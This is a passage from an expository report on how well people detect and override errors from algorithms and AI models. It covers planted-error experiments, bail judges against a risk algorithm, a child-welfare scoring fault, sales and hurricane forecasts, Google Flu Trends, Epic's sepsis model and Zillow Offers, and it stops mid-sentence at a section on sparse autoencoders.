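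The files contained few defects, and none for two of the requirements, so the study is better evidence that the assistant reduced needless objections than that it helped students find bad claims. For example, when students objected to the stated balance of a debt, those without the assistant were right 30% of the time and those with it were right 57% of the time.

### Experts who spotted planted errors

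In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts could tell when an AI judge of teaching videos was wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They later screened the altered scores and kept 26 that experts could recognise as errors from the video itself.

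Given one planted error and one correct score, experts would on average agree less with the planted error 77% of the time, counting ties as half. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. The usefulness of these objections depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 scores were badly wrong, experts with these rates would object to 44 of the bad scores and 90 of the good ones. About two-thirds of their objections would then be mistaken, so a company would want to treat an objection as a reason to review the score, not to override it automatically.

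The experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. They had scored every video before seeing the AI's score, so keeping their rating was often the right response to a planted error rather than a failure to act on what they had noticed. The same reluctance probably left some of their own mistakes uncorrected when the AI's score was right.

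When the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores. The experts may have improved partly because they were rating the videos a second time, and no group did so without the AI for comparison. The researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' unaided scores.

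Judging first evidently didn't have the same result here as in the heart-sound study, where people gave up right answers. This could be because Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong and required them to say how far they agreed with each score, whereas Schlicker and colleagues told their participants that the system was 96% accurate. Answering independently first may protect people from the system's errors only if they have some reason to stand by their answer.

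### Skill, evidence, feedback and the size of the error

No experiment here varied all the conditions that might affect whether people notice that a model is wrong, so comparisons between the experiments are only suggestive. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. The cues have to be available in time, and the person has to be able to recognise them.

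People's skill at a task clearly affects how well they do it with an AI. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 on average when people alone were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 behind the AI alone when the AI was better. They describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, which rose to 69% with the AI. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, which rose to 90% with the AI. People who know more about birds are probably also better at telling when the AI has misidentified one.

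But the heart-sound experiment shows that skill isn't enough. In its last three blocks, unaided participants did better than the system, but they had no way to learn this, and seeing its advice made participants worse. Specialists may also gain little from advice that helps beginners. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

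Having evidence to check may partly make up for a lack of skill. A law student can see whether a cited page contains the date of a debtor's last payment without years of practice, but a medical student who hears a faint murmur has nothing comparable to consult. This fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The videos in *EduPanel* also had limits as evidence. In one about cell division, the narration put DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI noticed the error, but all 12 experts had initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

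An explanation is not necessarily evidence in this sense. Shi and colleagues showed raters three answers with supporting arguments, but an argument for a wrong answer can sound as good as one for a right answer. They cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

People also have to look at the right evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The overseers ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they detected varied substantially. A manager therefore can't tell from an overseer's confidence, or from how much checking she did, whether she would have found an error.

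Feedback seems less necessary when the evidence is good. Neither Worledge and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues describe telling reviewers the right answers as they worked, and their reviewers still caught many errors. When people can't check an output directly, as with a sales forecast, they learn when to trust the model mainly from its results. This fits the experiment by De Baets and Harvey described earlier, in which people came to rely more on good forecasting models with experience. But Berger and colleagues point out that feedback has to be accurate and prompt, and the chair company can't get prompt feedback on its five-month timber forecasts.

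For the teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off. The study included no errors smaller than two points, which would presumably have been harder to catch. A system can also fail badly without any single error standing out. The heart-sound system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, but each wrong answer was still either "normal" or "abnormal", so it looked no different from a right one.

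A gradual decline in a sales model could go unnoticed for the same reason. A planner would reject a forecast of 10,000 chairs for a month when sales are usually 1,000, but she would have little reason to question a forecast of 1,100. If drift makes the model forecast 10% too high every month, each forecast might look plausible to her. A record of past forecasts could reveal the problem. If an unbiased model is equally likely to be too high or too low each month, independently of the other months, six forecasts in a row will all be too high only one time in 64.

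## Records of people overriding algorithms at work

In the experiments on noticing errors, the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. Researchers studying overrides at work have only the organisation's records, which often lack the outcome needed to tell whether an override was right.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. The court later learns whether a released defendant missed a hearing or was arrested for a new crime, either of which counts as pretrial misconduct, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes are known.

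Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants. The judge releases 70 of those 80, plus 10 whom the algorithm would have detained. If 10 of the 70 and 3 of the 10 commit misconduct, the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases is 13 out of 80, or about 16%.

The court's records cannot show whether the judge's overrides helped or did harm, because there is no record of how many of the 10 people she detained against the algorithm's advice would have committed misconduct if released. Of the 70 people the algorithm would have released who did go free, 10 committed misconduct, or about 14%. Judged on that rate alone, her overrides seem to have done harm. If 6 of the 10 detained people would also have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would have been 16 out of 80, or 20%, and her overrides helped. If only one would have, the algorithm's rate would have been about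 14%, and they did harm.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which uses records from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 98% assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved perfectly if released, and zero assuming that all of them would have committed misconduct.

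### Using the luck of the draw between judges

The city's judges work in rotating shifts, so which judge hears the case of someone arrested at a given time and place is close to random. Each judge therefore gets a similar mix of defendants. If a judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for the whole mix, including the people stricter judges would detain.

If no judge releases every defendant, researchers can plot the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the share he releases, then extend the line to 100%. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. They made the same estimate for defendants below various risk scores. The algorithm recommended releasing a little over 80% of defendants, and the estimate for that group was 13.8%. The line doesn't have to extend far for low-risk defendants,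 because many judges release nearly all of them.

The researchers could then compare each judge with the algorithm:

*Δ* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm).

Here *M*(judge) is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. *M*(algorithm) is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest risk scores. Because the number is the same, *Δ* measures the judge's skill separately from her leniency. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends, but agrees with it about who is riskiest, gets a *Δ* of zero. A positive *Δ* means that her disagreements about who is riskiest made the decisions worse.

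### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a hearing and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm was a simple points system that used facts such as age and previous arrests. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it was to release and 54% where it was to detain.

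Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery would have. This figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

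The people the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone. As a group, then, the judges seem to have detained slightly safer people than they released. Releasing everyone would still lead to more misconduct in total. Of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would lead to about 147 cases.

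The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Individual records are too noisy to identify these judges reliably, but the differences between judges weren't just luck. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

These results depend on the extended lines and on the assumption that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. Relying on the extended lines seems fairly safe, because at least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for everyone else. The assumption about judges' aims is harder to check. Judges might care more about violent crimes than missed hearings, but 91% did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.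 A judge might also break the rules by releasing someone because he has a job or a family to support. Angelova and colleagues looked for such motives by repeating the analysis for defendants of different races, ages and education levels and for more and less serious charges. At least 74% of judges did worse in every group. This makes hidden motives a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out sympathies unrelated to those categories.

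### What the better judges did with extra information

To study how judges differed, the researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, so the group probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm. The researchers describe this part of their evidence as suggestive.

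Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did, at similar risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm also used. In other jobs, how often people override an algorithm can be a better sign of how good their decisions are. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires.

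The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't use. The researchers fitted a model to each group's past decisions, using only the algorithm's inputs, and estimated how well the judges would have done if they had followed it. Following the model would have improved the weaker judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had found with clinicians. The better judges would have done worse, so they must have been getting something useful from the other information.

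Some of this information was in the report. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely than the better judges to release people with an aggravating factor, such as a perceived threat to the community, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the report had no information about what the defendant could afford. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race.

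Weaker judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

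These judges usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so their extra knowledge rarely came from talking to the defendant. A better algorithm might use some of that knowledge. Even without new inputs, a more sophisticated model cut misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points and did better than an estimated 95% of judges.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

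*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied people who had much better information for correcting an algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. One of its models predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and another predicted whether someone would call about the child again. The tool displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, it labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

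A technical fault made some database queries incorrectly return zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some calls. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores, which let them compare the workers' decisions on 11,802 cases with both the displayed and corrected scores.

Workers sent 66% of the calls labelled mandatory to be investigated. Among calls that had the label only because of wrong data, they sent 57%. They were better at recognising scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. When scores were too high, workers were noticeably more sceptical only in the top range.

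Workers investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. But the share of such calls that workers investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. It is hard to see how the tool could have caused the rise if the displayed score made no difference to these calls. Very large errors were rare, so the rates for those calls may be too imprecise to show a difference.

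Besides the score, the workers had the call they had heard and the county's records of the family's history, where the data that the tool had misread were still correct. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. A worker could therefore respond correctly to a serious case by giving the call and the records more weight, without suspecting that the score was wrong. This means that good overrides of single scores don't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault in the system. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

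The corrected score is only what the algorithm would have displayed without the fault, so a worker who departed from it may have been right. The closest available measure of the outcome is whether a social worker opened a case after visiting the family. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, this happened in more than half of those whose score was too low and about 15% of the others. That supports the workers' choices, but opening a case is another official's decision, not a measure of harm to the child. Calls that workers closed without an investigation have no such result, the same problem as with bail. The study therefore can't show how many children in danger the workers missed, or whether they did better overall than a correctly functioning tool would have alone.

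### Which changes to sales forecasts helped

Sales records avoid part of this problem, because a company normally knows what it sold whether or not a planner changed the forecast. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on their review meetings. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their statistical forecasts. The food company adjusted 91%, while the retailer, which made more than 26,000 forecasts a week, adjusted about 8%.

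At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters need a good reason to make a large change, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, while many small changes only show that the forecaster is doing something. At one company, 17 review meetings a month took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

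Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, meaning that actual sales fell below the original forecast. For example, a planner might raise a forecast from 1,000 chairs to 1,100 when the company goes on to sell 950. A change in the wrong direction always increases the error. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) also found that upward changes were in the wrong direction more often than downward ones, and took this as a sign of general optimism.

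Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the three companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. This probably exaggerates the difference. Percentage error penalises high forecasts more than low ones, as the experiment on choosing models showed, so it makes downward changes look better than they are. Downward changes can also look right because the factory then made less, as with the planner's cut to the March chair forecast. But neither problem explains why so many upward changes were in the wrong direction, and optimism remains a plausible cause.

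The retailer's upward changes more than doubled the error, from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters often weren't trying to predict the most likely sales. They were estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, so they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 to avoid running out. They still called the result a forecast, and had never worked out what risk of running out the company should accept. Scoring their changes against actual sales was unfair to them, but a colleague who took the number as a prediction of likely sales would have been misled.

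In the 2025 study of six sets of company data, Fildes and colleagues found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments again helped, especially large ones. The researchers found little evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, and concluded that planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, so a company may be able to keep its planners' knowledge while removing some of their optimism.

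A rule that favours downward changes wouldn't suit every company. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of a car-parts retailer whose managers can override a model's advice on what each shop should stock. They did so in 48% of decisions, and roughly four in five of those overrides (38% of all decisions) were probably unwarranted. The managers did improve decisions about new products and about products with volatile demand, where past data are a poor guide.

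Only 7% of overrides reduced stock at shops the company owned, compared with 37% at shops with independent owners, who preferred to tie up less cash. These reductions often removed parts that would probably have sold, though a shop can't observe sales of a part it doesn't stock. The managers seem to have given in to the owners, much as the British planners may have absorbed the enthusiasm of their colleagues in sales. Whether the harmful overrides went up or down depended on who was putting pressure on the people making them.

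People may override newer models more often even when those models don't make more errors. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers react more strongly to errors from AI forecasts than to errors from traditional models that perform equally well.

### Hurricane forecasters and their models

Every year, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a report comparing its forecasts with those of the models its forecasters use. Every six hours during a storm, a forecaster studies the output of several models and issues an official forecast of the storm's position and strongest winds for up to five days ahead. After the season, the centre scores the official forecasts and the models against its best reconstruction of each storm's path.

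*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, the first in which the centre used AI models in live forecasting. The table gives average position errors for Atlantic storms in nautical miles (one is about 1.85 km). It includes only occasions when all the models were available in time for the forecaster to use.

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
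|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| European physical model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US physical model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Average of several models | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| Average corrected for past errors | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |

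A physical model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The baseline uses only the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms. The official forecast beat both physical models and the ordinary average at every range in the table. The corrected average, which weights models by their past performance, came close to the official forecast and was slightly better at five days.

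The forecasters would have done better by copying DeepMind's model for forecasts up to three days ahead. Its error at two days was 16% smaller than theirs. In the eastern Pacific, its error at five days was 87.3 nautical miles, 22% smaller than the official forecast's 111.9. However, the forecasters had no full season of results from which to judge how far to trust it, and it wasn't available for the first storms of the year. A model picked as the best after the season has probably also had some luck. The Atlantic table covers 170 forecasts at one day and only 59 at five days, many of them for the same few storms.

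The official wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as DeepMind's model in the Atlantic and more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. When Atlantic storms strengthened very quickly from 2023 to 2025, forecasters' errors were also smaller than the models' at almost every lead time.

Over those three years, though, the official forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions were only about as accurate as the best model averages. The forecasters performed well, but this gives little support to the idea that they weigh the same evidence better than a formula does. Their predictions for four and five days ahead did change less from one forecast to the next than those of the main models and averages, which matters to people planning an evacuation. Forecasters can also make sense of models that disagree. Before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the models' predictions varied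 widely. According to NOAA, the centre's parent agency, the official forecast four days before landfall misplaced the storm by only 11 nautical miles, although DeepMind's model did comparably well over the storm as a whole.

The centre judges forecasters by their skill as well as their error. Skill is the percentage by which they improve on the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

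In 2025, Atlantic storms were harder to predict, and the average error of the official three-day wind speed forecast rose to 15.8 knots, from 10.9 knots over the previous five years. The baseline's error rose even more, from 19.2 to 31.6 knots. The official forecast's skill, which is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's, therefore improved from 43% to 50%. A manager who looked only at the official forecast's error might wrongly conclude that the forecasters had got worse.

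### Feedback, information and pressure

The four kinds of work can't be ranked by how good people are at overriding algorithms, because the researchers measured this differently. They tested whether the judges did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but only whether the hotline workers responded sensibly to the algorithm's faults. The jobs also differ in several ways at once.

| Work | When the outcome is known | Information outside the algorithm | Pressure on the person |
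|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Before the case ends, for released defendants only | Notes on health, threats and circumstances | Public scrutiny, especially before elections |
| Child-welfare calls | After an investigation, for investigated calls only | The call itself and the correct records | Need for approval to close a high-risk call |
| Sales forecasts | At the end of the period, though low stock can hide demand | News about promotions and customers | Optimistic colleagues, or shop owners short of cash |
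| Hurricane forecasts | Within five days, for every forecast | Other models and live observations | Published scores and accuracy targets |

Hurricane forecasters get by far the best feedback. They learn where every storm went, and their forecasts don't change its path. A bail judge never learns whether a person he detained would have behaved well. Even when a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge who hears the new case is usually not the one who released him. Consistent with this, years of experience didn't predict which judges did well. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because company planners can usually compare their forecasts with sales, and their changes still improved the forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products. Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the companies they observed kept effective records of why planners had made each change,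 so planners had little chance to learn which reasons were good.

Extra information helped most when it was easy to check and had a clear meaning, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A hotline worker who finds a history of neglect in the county's records doesn't have to guess whether it matters, but a judge may give far too much weight to a missing telephone number.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps because a judge who follows one has some protection from blame. If so, a judge may accept a recommendation without believing it, and her acceptance is weak evidence that she thinks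 the algorithm works.

Closer public attention doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed. Voters are likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a murder, but not about a harmless person who spent months in jail. The hurricane centre, by contrast, scores every forecast, so its forecasters can't improve their record by avoiding only the errors that make the news.

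## Four cases in which a method was questioned or dropped

Overrides happen often enough for researchers to count them, but organisations seldom stop using a method altogether, so most evidence about replacing methods comes from single cases. This section covers Google's published flu estimate, a hospital sepsis warning system, a house-buying business, and a research technique for studying neural networks. The flu estimate is the easiest to judge because anyone could check it against official figures every week.

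### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, describes how they and other Google engineers built the model.

1. They measured how often people in each region searched for each of about 50 million terms, as a share of all searches there that week.
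2. They kept the small set of terms that had tracked the CDC's past figures most closely, and added up their shares.
3. They fitted a straight line relating that total to the CDC's figures. The line then turned each new week's searches into an estimate of doctor visits.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009. Google revised the model that September, and according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the new version tracked the second wave better. Over the four years from the launch to the 2012–13 season, the average error was 0.30 percentage points and the largest was 1.13. These results gave Google reason to trust the revision.

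In January 2013, Keith Winstein, a graduate student in computer science at MIT, noticed that Google's flu estimates were far above the CDC's. WBUR's *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013) quoted his warning that this might become a "cautionary tale" about relying on such models. His chart in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013) showed a gap of 6.3 percentage points for the week ending 19 January. Google later put its own estimate for that week at 10.56% and the CDC's at 4.52%, a gap of 6.04 points. The two gaps probably differ because the CDC revises its figures as late reports arrive.

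The overestimates had started long before Winstein's warning. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was 2.86% and the CDC's was 1.74%. An engineer looking at the gap in percentage points would have seen an error of about one point, but the estimate was nearly two-thirds too high. The problem took about 17 months to become public, although the CDC published a figure every week that could be compared with Google's.

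Copeland and colleagues explain that Google evaluated the model after each season but didn't update it annually, because the 2009 version had kept performing well. But one of them, Stefansen, later wrote in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (2014) that the original model was retrained once a year. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Annual updates might not have been enough anyway. When Google tested the same model retrained on data up to 2012, the estimate for the worst week was 8.21%, still almost four percentage points too high.

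Google blamed news coverage for leading healthy people to search for flu. Its engineers had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but designed it for news stories that fade within a week, not for coverage that lasts all winter. Lazer and colleagues found this explanation weak because the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic also got heavy coverage, and the large errors of 2011–12 came before the coverage that Google blamed. They suspected that changes to Google's search engine had altered what people searched for, and they criticised the engineers for leaving recent CDC reports out of the model.

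Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that an obvious baseline, repeating the CDC's latest figure, was more accurate than Flu Trends. They see this as a case for simple rules in fast-changing situations. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that forecasters should routinely test complex models against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity explains the result. The baseline adapts as soon as a new official figure arrives, whereas Flu Trends used the same equation all season.

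Castle's objection affects whether the model needed replacing. Google should have dropped its model if the naive forecast won because it was simple, but if the forecast won because it used new data, Google could have kept the model and given it the same data.

Later tests support keeping the search data. Google revised the model for 2013–14, and Lazer and colleagues scored it over the next 30 weeks. Its average error was 0.211 points, compared with 0.233 for a forecast from older CDC figures and the time of year, a difference that could easily be chance. A forecast that combined both sources had an error of 0.085. With 30 weeks of national data, this improvement could also be chance, but the combination was clearly better across the ten regions they also tested. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Flu Trends to past official figures cut the out-of-sample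 error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history the researchers used.

Kandula and Shaman think Google Flu Trends' reputation as a failure is "probably misplaced" (*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, 2019). They corrected each week's estimate using official figures and search estimates from the preceding weeks. This reduced the average squared error by 44% overall, and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the incomplete figures the CDC first releases for each week. The correction used only data available at the time, but the researchers designed it years later, when they already knew what kind of error to correct.

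Google added current CDC data to its Flu Trends model for 2014–15, though Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement that season. In August 2015, Google stopped publishing estimates and offered the search data to researchers at Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). According to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, Google said the change didn't reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy. Google never said it ended Flu Trends because the model failed, although many people remember it that way.

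### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly, so hospitals want to detect it early. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic's sepsis model performed worse than Epic had reported when researchers at hospitals tested it on their own patients, a check known as external validation. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, one of which covered nine hospital systems, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

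*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results that varied between hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on Epic's figure or the pooled one to know how well the model worked for its own patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the gap. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because somebody had noticed the illness, too late for a warning to be much use.

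Epic released a second version in 2022, four years after the first. It uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems, on about 227,000 hospital visits. After switching, the hospitals sent alerts based on the new version but kept computing the old version's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site and on every measure, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The hospitals had tuned the new version locally, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the tuning rather than the new model.

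The table shows the new version's results when each hospital sets the alert threshold low enough to catch 60% of the sepsis cases included in the study.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

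At Michigan, this threshold would have flagged about 800 patients with sepsis in four months, along with more than 5,000 without it. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of its alarms were false than at Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer among its patients. A threshold copied from one hospital could also fail badly at another, since a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

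The last column shows patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic had recommended hiding the unreliable early scores for such patients, and the researchers excluded them. The model's 60% is therefore a share of the cases in which it could have given a warning.

A hospital that has replaced the old version still has to decide whether the new one adds anything to its doctors' judgement. Wong and colleagues compared the time of the model's alert with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. In the cases the model caught, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the hospital. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would therefore count as not having sepsis,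 and a correct alert about that patient would count as a false alarm. The figures can't show whether earlier alerts led to better treatment.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. To make an offer, it had to forecast what a home would sell for months later.

Zillow first showed public signs of trouble in October 2021, when it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company cited a renovation backlog and limited capacity. About two weeks later, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers. This time, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

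According to Michigan Public (2021), the programme had lost about $304 million in the third quarter because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, so a forecasting error could affect thousands of purchases before enough homes sold to reveal it.

Zillow noticed the problem itself, about three years after it started buying. Outsiders would have struggled to notice it earlier because they couldn't see its forecasts for individual homes. Barton compared the errors with what the company had expected, not with another method's errors, so his statement is not evidence that a better forecast existed. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company also cited how much capital it would need. A company can sensibly leave a business that depends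 on forecasts even if it has the best available model, because that model may still not be good enough.

Barton's explanation also doesn't separate the forecast from the offer. If a model predicts that a home will sell for $300,000 and someone raises the offer to $320,000 to buy more homes, the company loses money because of the override. As with the planner's changes to the chair forecasts, only records of both figures would show which one was wrong. The company's statement shows how it explained the loss to investors, but it doesn't show whether staff had overridden the model.

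An accurate forecast can also lead to bad purchases, because sellers decide which offers to accept. In a hypothetical set of 100 homes worth $300,000 each, a model values half at $285,000 and half at $315,000, so its errors cancel out, and the company offers those amounts. Owners often know their home's value more accurately than the model estimates it, so they are more likely to accept the high offers. If 10 owners accept low offers and 30 accept high ones, the company overpays by an average of $7,500 per home, even though a test on all 100 homes would show no bias in the model. Zillow's announcement doesn't show that this happened there, but the possibility is another reason why a loss on purchases is poor evidence about the model.

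### Sparse autoencoders

Neural networks such as language models represent each piece of text internally as long lists of numbers, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that researchers train to break these lists into parts that people can understand. If *x* is one of the lists, the autoencoder approximates it as

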